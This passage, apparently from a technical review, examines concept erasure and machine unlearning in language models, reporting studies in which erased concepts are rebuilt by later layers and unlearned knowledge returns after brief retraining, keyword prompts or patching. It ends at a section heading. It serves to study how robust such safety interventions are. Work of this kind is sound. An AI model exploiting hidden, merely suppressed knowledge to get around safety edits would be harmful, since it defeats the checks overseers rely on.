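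Fitting all the erasers on the intact model and switching them on together may fail, though it would be simpler. Each eraser would remove the covariance that its layer's input has in the intact model. Once the first eraser is active, the first layer receives different input and may write the concept along a different direction that the second eraser would not remove.

Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. They labelled pretraining text with an automatic tagger, then fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on about 4.2 million more. As a control, they erased a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. They also tried SAL, an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives each model's perplexity in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for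 a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Intact | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
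| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than predictions based on token frequencies alone, so the edits must have disrupted later computation as well as removing grammatical information. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model, which they attribute to the loss of other useful features. The random subspace is also a weak control, because a random direction usually carries little information that the model uses.

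Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it at any layer up to layer 8 changed the model's predictions only mildly, and erasing it at layer 11 damaged them most, even though probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model uses the concept mainly at layer 11. But after an early edit, the model also has more layers in which it could rebuild the concept, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

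### Two models in which a removed direction had little lasting effect

Researchers who want to suppress a behaviour often assume that later layers will undo an edit made at only one layer. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction fitted at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the training and test items were swapped.

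Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured how an erased quantity returns layer by layer in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They used AION-1, a transformer that encodes images and brightness measurements of galaxies, to predict redshift, a proxy for a galaxy's distance. The prediction depends partly on how far a galaxy's light spreads across the image, so they used LEACE to erase this spatial extent from the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks.

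The measure of readability was R², the share of variance that a linear probe explains. A control eraser, fitted to shuffled labels, removed a direction unrelated to spatial extent.

| Where the probe reads | Quantity | Intact | Erased | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output | Spatial extent | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| After block 2's attention | Spatial extent | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
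| End of the encoder | Spatial extent | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Block 1 output | Redshift | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| End of the encoder | Redshift | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention sub-layer almost completely restored spatial extent. Redshift recovered only partly, so the restored representation did not fully replace the original. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the encoder recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

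A second case, measured by a model's answers instead of by probes, comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same stack of 48 layers four times. They used the Jacobian lens to find the direction of the concept on which a question depended, and removed it during the second loop only. All 42 of the model's correct answers stayed correct. They then removed, at each layer and position in the same loop, the ten token directions that best reconstructed the activation, and only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. When they removed ten random token directions, 87% to 97% of answers stayed correct across the three models they tested.

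Wang and Reid conclude that the next loop can restore one deleted direction but not the wider subspace. A simpler possible explanation for the first result is that the concept was never lost. If the concept is Italy, directions for "Italian" or "Rome" may have carried it throughout. The second result could partly reflect general damage to the activation. The control deleted random directions, which contain less of an activation than directions chosen to reconstruct it, so the control removed less.

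A related experiment gives better evidence of rebuilding. Wang and Reid replaced the concept with another one during loop 2 and tracked the ranks of the original and new answers. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Replacing the concept in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone.

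### Where a returning concept comes from

In an ordinary transformer, later layers receive only the residual stream at all positions. If they rebuild a concept after an edit at every position, the edited activations must still have contained enough information to determine it. That information could be in several places.

One source of the rebuilt concept may be information at other tokens. Zhang and colleagues fitted their eraser to the average over a galaxy's 585 tokens and applied it to each token. This guarantees that spatial extent can't be read linearly from the average, but it doesn't constrain single tokens. Suppose that in extended galaxies, half the tokens have a value of +1 along some direction and half have −1, while in compact galaxies all have zero. The average is zero for both kinds. An attention head that puts three-quarters of its weight on the positive tokens and the rest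 on the negative ones gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for extended galaxies and zero for compact ones, so spatial extent is readable again. This could explain why one attention sub-layer was enough to rebuild the concept, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

A concept's information can also spread to other positions before the edit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pairs of images that differed in one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replaced an image classifier's activations at the cue's positions with those from the image without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this undid. The replacement typically stopped working between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, depending on the model and dataset. In about 80% to 89% of cases, the cue's influence had started to spread to other positions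 before that point. An edit confined to the positions where a concept first appears can therefore come too late. The study doesn't test whether later layers rebuild a removed concept, because the edit replaced whole activations and left other positions alone.

Later layers can also rebuild a concept from nonlinear traces left after erasure. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image model to classify birds while using LEACE to erase the background from the activations at layer 9. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked images with one background above images with the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 9, a new linear probe scored 0.59 and a nonlinear probe scored more than 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes worked again. LEACE had equalised the average activations for the two backgrounds,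 but the activations still varied in different directions around those averages, and later layers turned this difference into one that linear probes could detect.

Fel and colleagues trained the model with the eraser in place, so training could have strengthened the nonlinear trace, a possibility Belrose and colleagues raised in 2023. The result is therefore weaker evidence about frozen models, although the mechanism could also occur in them because it requires only a nonlinear layer and unequal variation.

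A model can also recompute a concept from the evidence that first led to it. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, without using the word "Italy". Removing Italy from the activations may leave "boot" and "country", which a later layer could combine to infer Italy again. These clues are also a nonlinear trace, since a linear probe can't read Italy from them, but the model doesn't need a hidden code for Italy to rebuild the concept.

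The clearest evidence of recomputation comes from Huginn, a looped model that receives an encoding of the original text again on every pass. Wang and Reid ran it for 16 passes. When they substituted another prompt's encoding partway through, the output changed to that prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the substitution began at pass 12. When they removed the encoding from pass 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass. The model therefore had to keep recomputing the answer for it to persist. Ordinary transformers do not receive the input again at later layers, so this result does not show how often they recompute an erased concept.

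Unlike these sources, relaxed opposition does not by itself bring the concept back, though it can reduce an edit's effect on the output. It could make the concept readable again only if the eraser had also been suppressing a second copy that the edit missed.

### What natural erasure would do to an edit

Two consequences follow from how natural erasers work, though both are deductions from the arithmetic of the residual stream, not experimental results. As in the earlier ablation example, suppose one component writes 1.0, here along a concept's direction, and a later eraser writes −0.7. The result of an edit depends on which copies of the concept it removes.

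| | Original signal | Eraser writes | Left in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Edit removes the signal and the eraser's input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit removes the signal but misses the copy the eraser reads | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

In the second row, as with an ablation, the edit removes 1.0 but the final stream loses only 0.3. With a complete eraser, the final stream would lose nothing, apart from effects through components that use the signal between the edit and the eraser. If the eraser removes more than the original signal, as the six heads in GELU-4L sometimes do, the edit would increase the final amount along the direction. A small change in the output is therefore poor evidence that the model did not need the concept.

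To detect this, a researcher could erase the concept twice, once with all later components free to respond and once with the suspected eraser's output fixed at its value from the unedited run. In the example, the second run would leave −0.7 in the stream, so the signal would fall by the full 1.0. The difference between the runs measures how much the eraser's opposition weakened in the first. Repeating the comparison with weaker edits would show whether the eraser is a counterweight.

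None of the concept-erasure studies above made this comparison. Janiak et al. and Patrawala et al. came closest. They reduced or removed a signal and found that the opposition shrank with it, but the signal was the output of a head or a layer rather than a concept.

The location of the edit also matters. In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased the concept just after normalisation, from the copy of the stream that a block reads. This kind of edit could remove a natural eraser's input but leave the signal in the stream itself, so that in the example 1.0 would remain instead of 0.3. Later blocks could not read the signal linearly, because scrubbing edits their inputs too, but it could still reach the final unembedding if nothing erased it there.

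The third row of the table shows the second consequence. The edit removes the signal, but the eraser reads the concept from another position or direction and still writes −0.7, so the concept returns with its sign reversed. If the direction had raised the logit of "she" for women and lowered it for men, an edit meant to make the model neutral would instead lower it for women and raise it for men.

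A newly fitted probe would still detect the reversed signal, because it can learn a negative weight. It might even detect the concept better than before, since −0.7 is further from zero than 0.3. A probe fitted on the intact model would be wrong more often than right. To test for a reversal, one can therefore run both probes on every layer after the edit and look for layers where the new probe scores above chance and the old one scores below it. Removing the suspected eraser should then make the reversed signal disappear.

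Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small could produce either consequence. It attends to an earlier "love" when the current position predicts "love", but the vector it writes comes from the earlier position. Erasing the prediction should weaken that attention, so the head should suppress "love" less. But McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of the head's attention from the prediction, so some of it might survive the edit and lower the score of "love" further.

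No study described here looked for a reversed signal and then removed its source. Zhang and colleagues' R² values can't show whether a signal was reversed, because a probe fitted to a signal and one fitted to its negative get the same score. Fel and colleagues used both their original linear probe and a new one, and both probes' scores recovered within two layers. A reversed signal would have pushed the original probe's score below 0.5, so the background returned with its original sign, at least in that model.

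## Unlearning that adds suppressors and leaves the knowledge in place

Unlike concept erasure, unlearning changes a model's weights, usually by training it further with the examples it should forget. *Position* (2026) argues that the result should resemble a model trained without those examples, and that making an answer less likely does not by itself meet that standard. Training a large model again from scratch costs too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights. Four of them recur in the research on how unlearning works:

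- Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less likely.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forgotten answers as dispreferred and compares the model with its original version, which limits how far the ascent can go.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations on forget data towards a random direction at one layer and keeps those on other data close to their original values.

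Any of these methods could lower an answer's probability by weakening the components that support it or strengthening those that oppose it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which happens. They call the components that learn to oppose the answer "spurious unlearning neurons".

### Support and opposition before and after unlearning

By "neuron", Yang and colleagues mean any single number in a hidden vector. This includes MLP activations, but also the entries of the vectors inside an attention layer, such as the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. A neuron's attribution score at one token is

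A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's value and P is the probability of the correct answer. If h is 2 and P rises by 0.1 for each unit of h, the score is 0.2. To a first approximation, P would fall by that much if h were zero. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it.

Each neuron has one score per token. Yang and colleagues took the highest as its support for the answer and the lowest as its opposition, before and after unlearning, and averaged the changes over the forget set:

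D⁺ = average of (highest A before − highest A after)

D⁻ = average of (lowest A before − lowest A after)

A neuron whose highest score falls from 0.20 to 0.15 has a D⁺ of 0.05, and one whose lowest score goes from −0.02 to −0.17 has a D⁻ of 0.15. The researchers ranked the neurons separately on each measure and summed the largest values. For most methods, the total rise in opposition was greater than the total fall in support. With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers, and the new opposition was mainly in the queries and keys.

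Part of this gap could come from the score itself. For a one-token answer with probability P, the softmax gives every slope ∂P/∂h a factor of P(1 − P). If unlearning lowered P from 0.99 to 0.5, this factor would rise from about 0.01 to 0.25, and every score would grow about 25-fold, even for neurons that affected the logits exactly as before. Opposition would then appear to rise without any apparent fall in support. The bias disappears if P drops to 0.01, so it depends on how far each method lowered P. Yang and colleagues did find that positive scores grew along with negative ones under gradient difference, which they interpret as competition between the two. Measuring effects on the logit instead of the probability would help settle this.

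They also used the logit lens, which doesn't depend on attribution, to compare the correct answer with a random wrong one at each layer. A model with no information about the answer would favour the correct one half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model favoured it only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model can do this much worse than chance only if it has some information about which answer is correct, although unlearning could have added that information.

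*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) found the same sign in output probabilities. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model the birth cities of invented people, then made the models unlearn some of them. Other copies were trained without those facts. In GPT-2 Small, the copy never taught those facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while two models unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36. About two-thirds of the gap was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the correct cities for people no model had learned about. The rest was specific to the people whose cities were unlearned.

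### Retraining the unlearned models

If the original support is still there, a little more training might bring the answers back. Yang and colleagues tested this with FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities, each with three possible answers. They made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 unlearn a forget set of 5% of the questions (about 33), then trained it on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest of that set. In a separate "benign" test, they trained the unlearned model on 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples.

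The table gives accuracy in per cent. The original model scored 91.92% on the forget set and 89.22% on retained questions. Every unlearned model scored 0% on the forget set before retraining. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, and KLUE updates only the 10% of MLP neurons it links to the target knowledge.

| Method | Retained questions, before retraining | Forgotten questions, after training on a tenth | After training on three-tenths | After benign training |
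|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.41 | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 |
| Gradient difference | 81.03 | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 |
| DPO | 81.47 | 31.58 | 46.67 | 15.34 |
| NPO | 77.59 | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 |
| RMU | 77.80 | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 |
| KLUE | 81.68 | 57.14 | 62.96 | 28.33 |
| SSIUU | 84.70 | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 |

The starting accuracy is 0% because of how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They stopped unlearning once accuracy fell to a third, the level of guessing, and then excluded any questions the model still answered correctly. A model that had lost the facts and guessed afresh after retraining would therefore score about 33%. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or RMU clearly exceed this after training on a tenth of the forget set, but those unlearned with NPO do not. None of the Llama results after benign training exceeds 33% either, so they are not clear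 evidence that knowledge returned. But benign training can restore knowledge in other models. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 63.64% accuracy after benign training.

The question sets are also very small. A tenth of the forget set is two or three questions, and each remaining question counts for 3 to 5 percentage points. Each reported score is the highest the model reached during retraining at any of three learning rates, averaged over three runs. Taking the highest score makes the test more likely to find recovery.

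A second dataset, TOFU, is about invented authors, so the models had to learn the facts before unlearning them. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. RMU scored 14.04 after unlearning and 87.97 after training on a tenth of the forget set, close to the original 90.42. Gradient difference rose from 19.32 to 45.41. After benign training, every method scored between 20 and 27, only slightly above the 19.71 that mismatched answers get.

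*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar recovery in Yi-6B. One version of gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and brief retraining returned it to about 77%. But the retraining used the whole forget set, so it could have taught the model the answers again. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on separate questions.

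Training a model on a few of the questions it has unlearned can restore its answers to others. To explain this, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning creates one inhibitor for the whole forget set, and that training on any part of the set removes it. They tested this by unlearning in stages. With two groups of examples, A and B, the model first unlearns A while continuing to train on B, which should force it to build an inhibitor specific to A. Then it unlearns both. Later training on B should leave A's inhibitor in place.

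In a one-layer transformer that predicts sequences of three tokens, accuracy on A fell from 0.91 to about 0.33 after both ordinary and staged unlearning. Training on B then raised it to 0.76 after ordinary unlearning, but only to 0.51 after staged unlearning. Combining staged unlearning with RMU also made a 7-billion-parameter model more resistant to relearning. However, training on B also raised accuracy on A in a linear classifier with 145 parameters, where unlearning had lowered weights that A and B shared, so this recovery doesn't require a separate suppressing component.

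### A penalty on new opposition

Yang and colleagues' remedy is SSIUU, which stands for "suppressing spurious unlearning neurons for robust unlearning". It adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss:

λ × Σ (A at the previous step − A at the current step)²

The sum covers every parameter whose current score is negative. To save computation, A is now the parameter's value times the slope of P with respect to that parameter. The penalty discourages new opposition but leaves alone any that existed before unlearning, because the model may need it for ordinary language.

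The penalty compares neighbouring steps, so it is smaller when a score changes gradually. A score that moves by 0.1 in one step adds 0.01 to the sum, while one that moves the same distance in ten equal steps adds only 0.001. Opposition could therefore still build up slowly. With the penalty's strength λ set to 0.0001, models that had unlearned FaithUn remained vulnerable to retraining, and at 0.01 they began to lose accuracy on retained questions.

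With λ at 0.001, SSIUU scored 14.81% on the forgotten questions after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, compared with 48.13% for gradient difference alone. It also kept more of the other knowledge, with 84.70% accuracy on retained questions. It beat NPO by only about one question on the forgotten set. On TOFU, its score still rose from 17.75 to 31.82 after retraining, so the removal may be incomplete.

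SSIUU reduced support for the forgotten answers across many layers instead of only the last few. Opposition to those answers also grew less, but this evidence is partly circular because SSIUU trains directly against that growth. Better evidence comes from the logit lens, which showed that after SSIUU the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one about half the time, as expected of a model without that knowledge.

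### Is this the same as natural suppression?

These suppressors resemble head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which opposes the name movers' support for "John". But head 10.7 learned to do this during pretraining, whereas the suppressors come from training that explicitly makes certain answers less likely.

The mechanism may also differ. Natural erasers write to the residual stream, but queries and keys only determine where a head attends. If a head stops attending to a celebrity's name, it may never bring the answer to the position where the model would use it, leaving no signal there for an eraser to cancel.

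Attribution can't settle this because it estimates the effect of a small change and extrapolates linearly. Yang and colleagues did not test whether ablating the neurons with the largest rise in opposition brings the answers back. That test would show whether these neurons suppress the answers, and gradually reducing the original signal would show whether the neurons respond to it.

Two other studies fit the explanation based on attention. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed words from the prompt one at a time to find which ones most supported the answer. For questions about news articles, an unlearned model still relied on much the same words in 69.6% of the cases where it kept the answer, but only 35.4% of the cases where it lost it. They then added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Focus on" followed by some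 of the original keywords. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of the forgotten news answers, compared with 33.8% for a baseline. The procedure gets several chances at each question because it tries many combinations of keywords, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't have relearned the answers through further training.

Kaleem's experiments give reason to doubt that unlearning always leaves the intact answer in the residual stream and suppresses it later. Kaleem made models that do work this way by freezing the lower layers during unlearning, which kept the facts there. In GPT-2 Small, probes distinguished these models from a model never taught the facts with scores of 0.81 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.52 to 0.61 on models unlearned with ordinary NPO. Yet after training on the facts about half of the forgotten people, the NPO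 models improved more on the other half than a never-taught model did. Kaleem had assigned the cities independently, so learning half of them could not help a model infer the rest. Something about the facts therefore remained in the weights, even though probes could barely find it in the activations.

### Whether unlearning recruits existing suppressors

Unlearning could also strengthen components that already opposed an answer, instead of building new ones. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Yang and colleagues' scores cover the model before unlearning, so they could be used for a first check of whether the neurons whose opposition grew most already had negative scores.

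The nearest evidence concerns toxic language. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) compares MLP neurons in four models before and after DPO training against toxic text. Training changed how strongly the neurons fired but hardly changed their write vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after.

A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its write vector points along a toxicity direction. The researchers took neurons whose contribution became less toxic after DPO and set their activations in the original model to their average post-DPO values. Some of these neurons had promoted toxicity and now promoted it less, while others had already opposed it and now did so more strongly. The table shows the average toxicity of the text each model then generated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

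| Model | Original | Promoters weakened | Existing opponents also strengthened | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.465 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.307 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In Llama, most of the reduction came from strengthening neurons that already opposed toxicity, while in the other three models, weakening neurons that promoted it contributed more. This split could depend on the order of the two steps. The experiment also left out neurons that became more toxic, which is why some results are lower than for full DPO. Calling the strengthened neurons "opponents" overstates what the study shows. Many write vectors will point slightly away from any given direction by chance, and the study does not show that these neurons had been suppressing toxic predictions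 in the way head 10.7 suppresses repeated words.

Ahmad and colleagues found a smaller hint when they compared models before and after instruction tuning. When a model gave a true-or-false verdict, two neurons clearly opposed that verdict after tuning but leaned only weakly that way before. Further training can therefore strengthen a weak existing tendency into clear opposition. Neither result shows that unlearning a fact works this way.

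### Where the knowledge remains

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) provided early evidence that unlearning leaves stored knowledge in place. In Llama and OLMo models, unlearning left the MLP neurons' write vectors mostly unchanged but changed how strongly those neurons fired. Restoring the original activations in only the last two or three MLP layers raised a knowledge recovery score to at least 0.8. But those activations came from the original model, so they could have contained the answer.

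Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reversed the direction of the transfer. They inserted an unlearned model's residual stream into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the answer. If the stream still contains the fact, the original model can continue to produce it. They compared the loss in log-probability with the loss from inserting the stream of a model that had never learned the fact:

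erasure at a layer = loss with the unlearned model / loss with the never-taught model

If the two losses are 0.5 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.25. The ratios are limited to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the layers that normally carry the fact, with more weight given to layers that carry more of it.

On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, training the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.251, gradient difference 0.515, NPO 0.619 and RMU 0.667. Two methods passed 0.77, the value that best separated models trained with and without the forget set. AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, scored 0.871. These are the best signs of deep removal among the methods tested, although UNDIAL's outputs still made it easy to tell that the model had seen the forget set.

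A high score does not rule out suppression. If an early component writes the negative of the answer, inserting the resulting stream into the original model will also lower the answer's probability. Since the ratio can't exceed 1, a model that suppresses an answer may score the same as one that never learned it.

The measure does avoid a mistake that the logit lens can make. In one model trained to prefer "I don't know", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 for the answer "historical fiction", while inserting the stream into the original model gave 0.209. Unlearning had changed how the middle layers represented the answer, so the unembedding could no longer decode it, but the original model's later layers still could.

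How easily a model forgets a fact also seems to depend on how deep in the network it processes that fact. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced the connections that mattered for each TOFU example before unlearning. Examples that were easy to unlearn relied on shorter pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones relied on longer pathways nearer the output. Replacing the standard forget set with hard examples lowered unlearning success by an average of 14.1 points on a 100-point scale.

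*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) studies models whose weights mix the original and unlearned versions. As the unlearned share increased, the models stopped reproducing text word for word before deeper forgetting occurred. A model could therefore pass a test that checks only for exact quotation before that deeper forgetting has happened. Comparisons along straight lines between sets of weights also suggested that most unlearning methods work differently inside the model from retraining without the data.

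Some of the remaining knowledge may be outside the layers that unlearning usually changes. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out that many methods edit only the MLP layers, although token embeddings also carry information. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for example, may link it to Harry Potter before the first layer runs. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into directions shared by small groups of tokens and subtracts the directions specific to the unwanted concept.

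The evaluation covered 18 concepts with four-option questions, where guessing would score 25% on average. After retraining on paragraphs about the concept, Llama 3.1 8B regained 70% to 76% accuracy with earlier methods, but only 35% when EMBER was combined with a related edit to the MLP layers. This is closer to removal than most results, though the MLP layers may still hold some facts that the altered embeddings no longer activate.

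Xu and colleagues also found one case of targeted forgetting that retraining did not seem to reverse. But strong resistance to retraining does not always mean the knowledge is gone. *DETER* (2026) describes models that learned to suppress biomedical text during pretraining. At about 1 billion parameters, such a model needed 2.09 million tokens of biomedical training to match a normally pretrained model, about 20 times as many as a model pretrained on data filtered to exclude the biomedical text. A model unlearned with RMU after pretraining needed only slightly more than the filtered model.

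## Small networks in which hiding and deletion can be told apart

Researchers rarely know every weight that helps a language model store a fact, so they must infer from tests whether unlearning removed it. In a small enough network, they can follow one piece of information from input to output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained such a network to stop reporting one of its inputs, then looked for that input inside the network.

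### Two features on one axis

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) nine times out of ten, and otherwise has a magnitude between 0.2 and 1. An encoder matrix E compresses the list into a hidden vector h with only four dimensions. A decoder matrix U and a set of biases b turn h into 16 outputs:

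h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Sixteen features can't each have their own dimension in a four-dimensional space. In the clearest case, Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, so together they contribute only the difference x_B − x_A. With ReLU, the decoder can still report either feature when only one is present, because B's output can pass on positive differences and A's output can pass on negative ones. But if A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, the difference is −0.3, the same as when A is 0.3 and B is absent, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

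Training sometimes produces this arrangement by itself. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder too, A and B ended up nearly opposite (cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 networks. When the data never contained A and B together, the count rose to 116 of 240.

GPT-2 and Gemma may show something similar. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found that the most frequently active features tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. The paper interprets each pair as describing a single axis. That axis could represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, so the pairs are weak evidence that language models put two unrelated concepts on one axis.

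### The cost of removing B and keeping A

Suppose a linear edit P of the hidden vector is meant to remove B's contribution and leave A's unchanged. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of A and B, with cosine similarity ρ. Projecting out v leaves u with a squared length of 1 − ρ², so nothing of A remains when ρ = −1. In that case u = −v, so any linear edit that removes B (Pv = 0) also removes A (Pu = −Pv = 0).

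If the directions are not exactly opposite, an edit can satisfy both Pu = u and Pv = 0, but it has to amplify something. Write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. Since P removes the v part, it has to rebuild all of u from the s part:

Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²)

P therefore stretches some vector by a factor of at least (1 − ρ²)^(−1/2), which is about 7.1 at ρ = −0.99. Noise along s grows by the same factor, as does any other feature's component along s.

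Samanta and colleagues measured the exactly opposite case in 30 networks. LEACE reduced the detection of B to chance but raised the mean squared error of A's output from 0.0203 to 0.0440. An output fixed at zero would have an expected error of about 0.041, so the edit effectively removed A as well. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers only the erased concept.

In language models, shared structure also makes unlearning one topic do more damage to performance on others. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. For part of the training, they routed what the models learned from biology articles into a few heads and neurons, and varied how long this lasted. They then made every model unlearn biology until its loss on biology text had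 risen by 0.4. With two of three unlearning methods, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much performance on other topics as the model with ordinary training. With the third method, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller. The routing could have changed other properties of the models too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

### Hiding B behind a threshold

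Samanta and colleagues next froze the encoder and trained the decoder to stop reporting B. They added B's squared output to the reconstruction loss:

L = average of [(1/16) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

The loss still includes B's reconstruction error, but it weights the new penalty 16 times as heavily. If B's true magnitude is t, the output with the lowest loss is t/17. Dividing B's decoder weights and bias by 17 would therefore be a good solution, and it would leave B exactly as easy to detect as before. In practice, training pushed B's output to zero on almost every input.

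The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher on a random input that contains B than on one that doesn't, with ties counted as half. Across 100 networks with opposite A and B, the AUROC was 0.505 after suppression, which is about chance. Restoring a single number, B's bias, to a value saved before suppression raised it to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 networks, the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression. Restoring only the bias after suppression brought it to 0.820, while restoring only B's decoder weights brought it to 0.557.

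As a simplified example of how the bias hides B, suppose B's score before the ReLU is x_B − x_A plus the bias, and suppression has lowered the bias from −0.1 to −1.2.

| Input | Score before ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with bias restored | Absolute value of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone at 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Neither A nor B | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A alone at 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

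The last column shows another repair that Samanta and colleagues tried, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value. This makes the negative scores that the ReLU had set to zero positive, so B's output goes up, but it goes up most when B is absent.

In the trained networks, the two repairs did about equally well on inputs that contained B, with a mean squared error of 0.223 for the restored bias and 0.229 for the absolute value. On inputs without B, the error was 0.0014 for the restored bias and 0.912 for the absolute value. The absolute value had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both repairs would count as recovery in an unlearning test that only checks whether the output rises on forgotten items.

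Changing the bias only partly restores the networks' ability to detect B. With the threshold set so that about 1% of inputs without B exceeded it, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs with B. Changing a bias moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't correct for other features that interfere with B's score.

The frozen encoder guarantees that B stays in the hidden vector. The more useful result is that a constant suppresses B's output by keeping the score below the threshold on every input. A natural eraser would instead read B and write its negative. Looking for neurons with opposed read and write vectors would therefore not find this kind of suppression.

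The result also depends on the ReLU. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't set every negative score to exactly zero. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output remained about as informative, with an AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.853 before.

### Why training the other outputs weakens B

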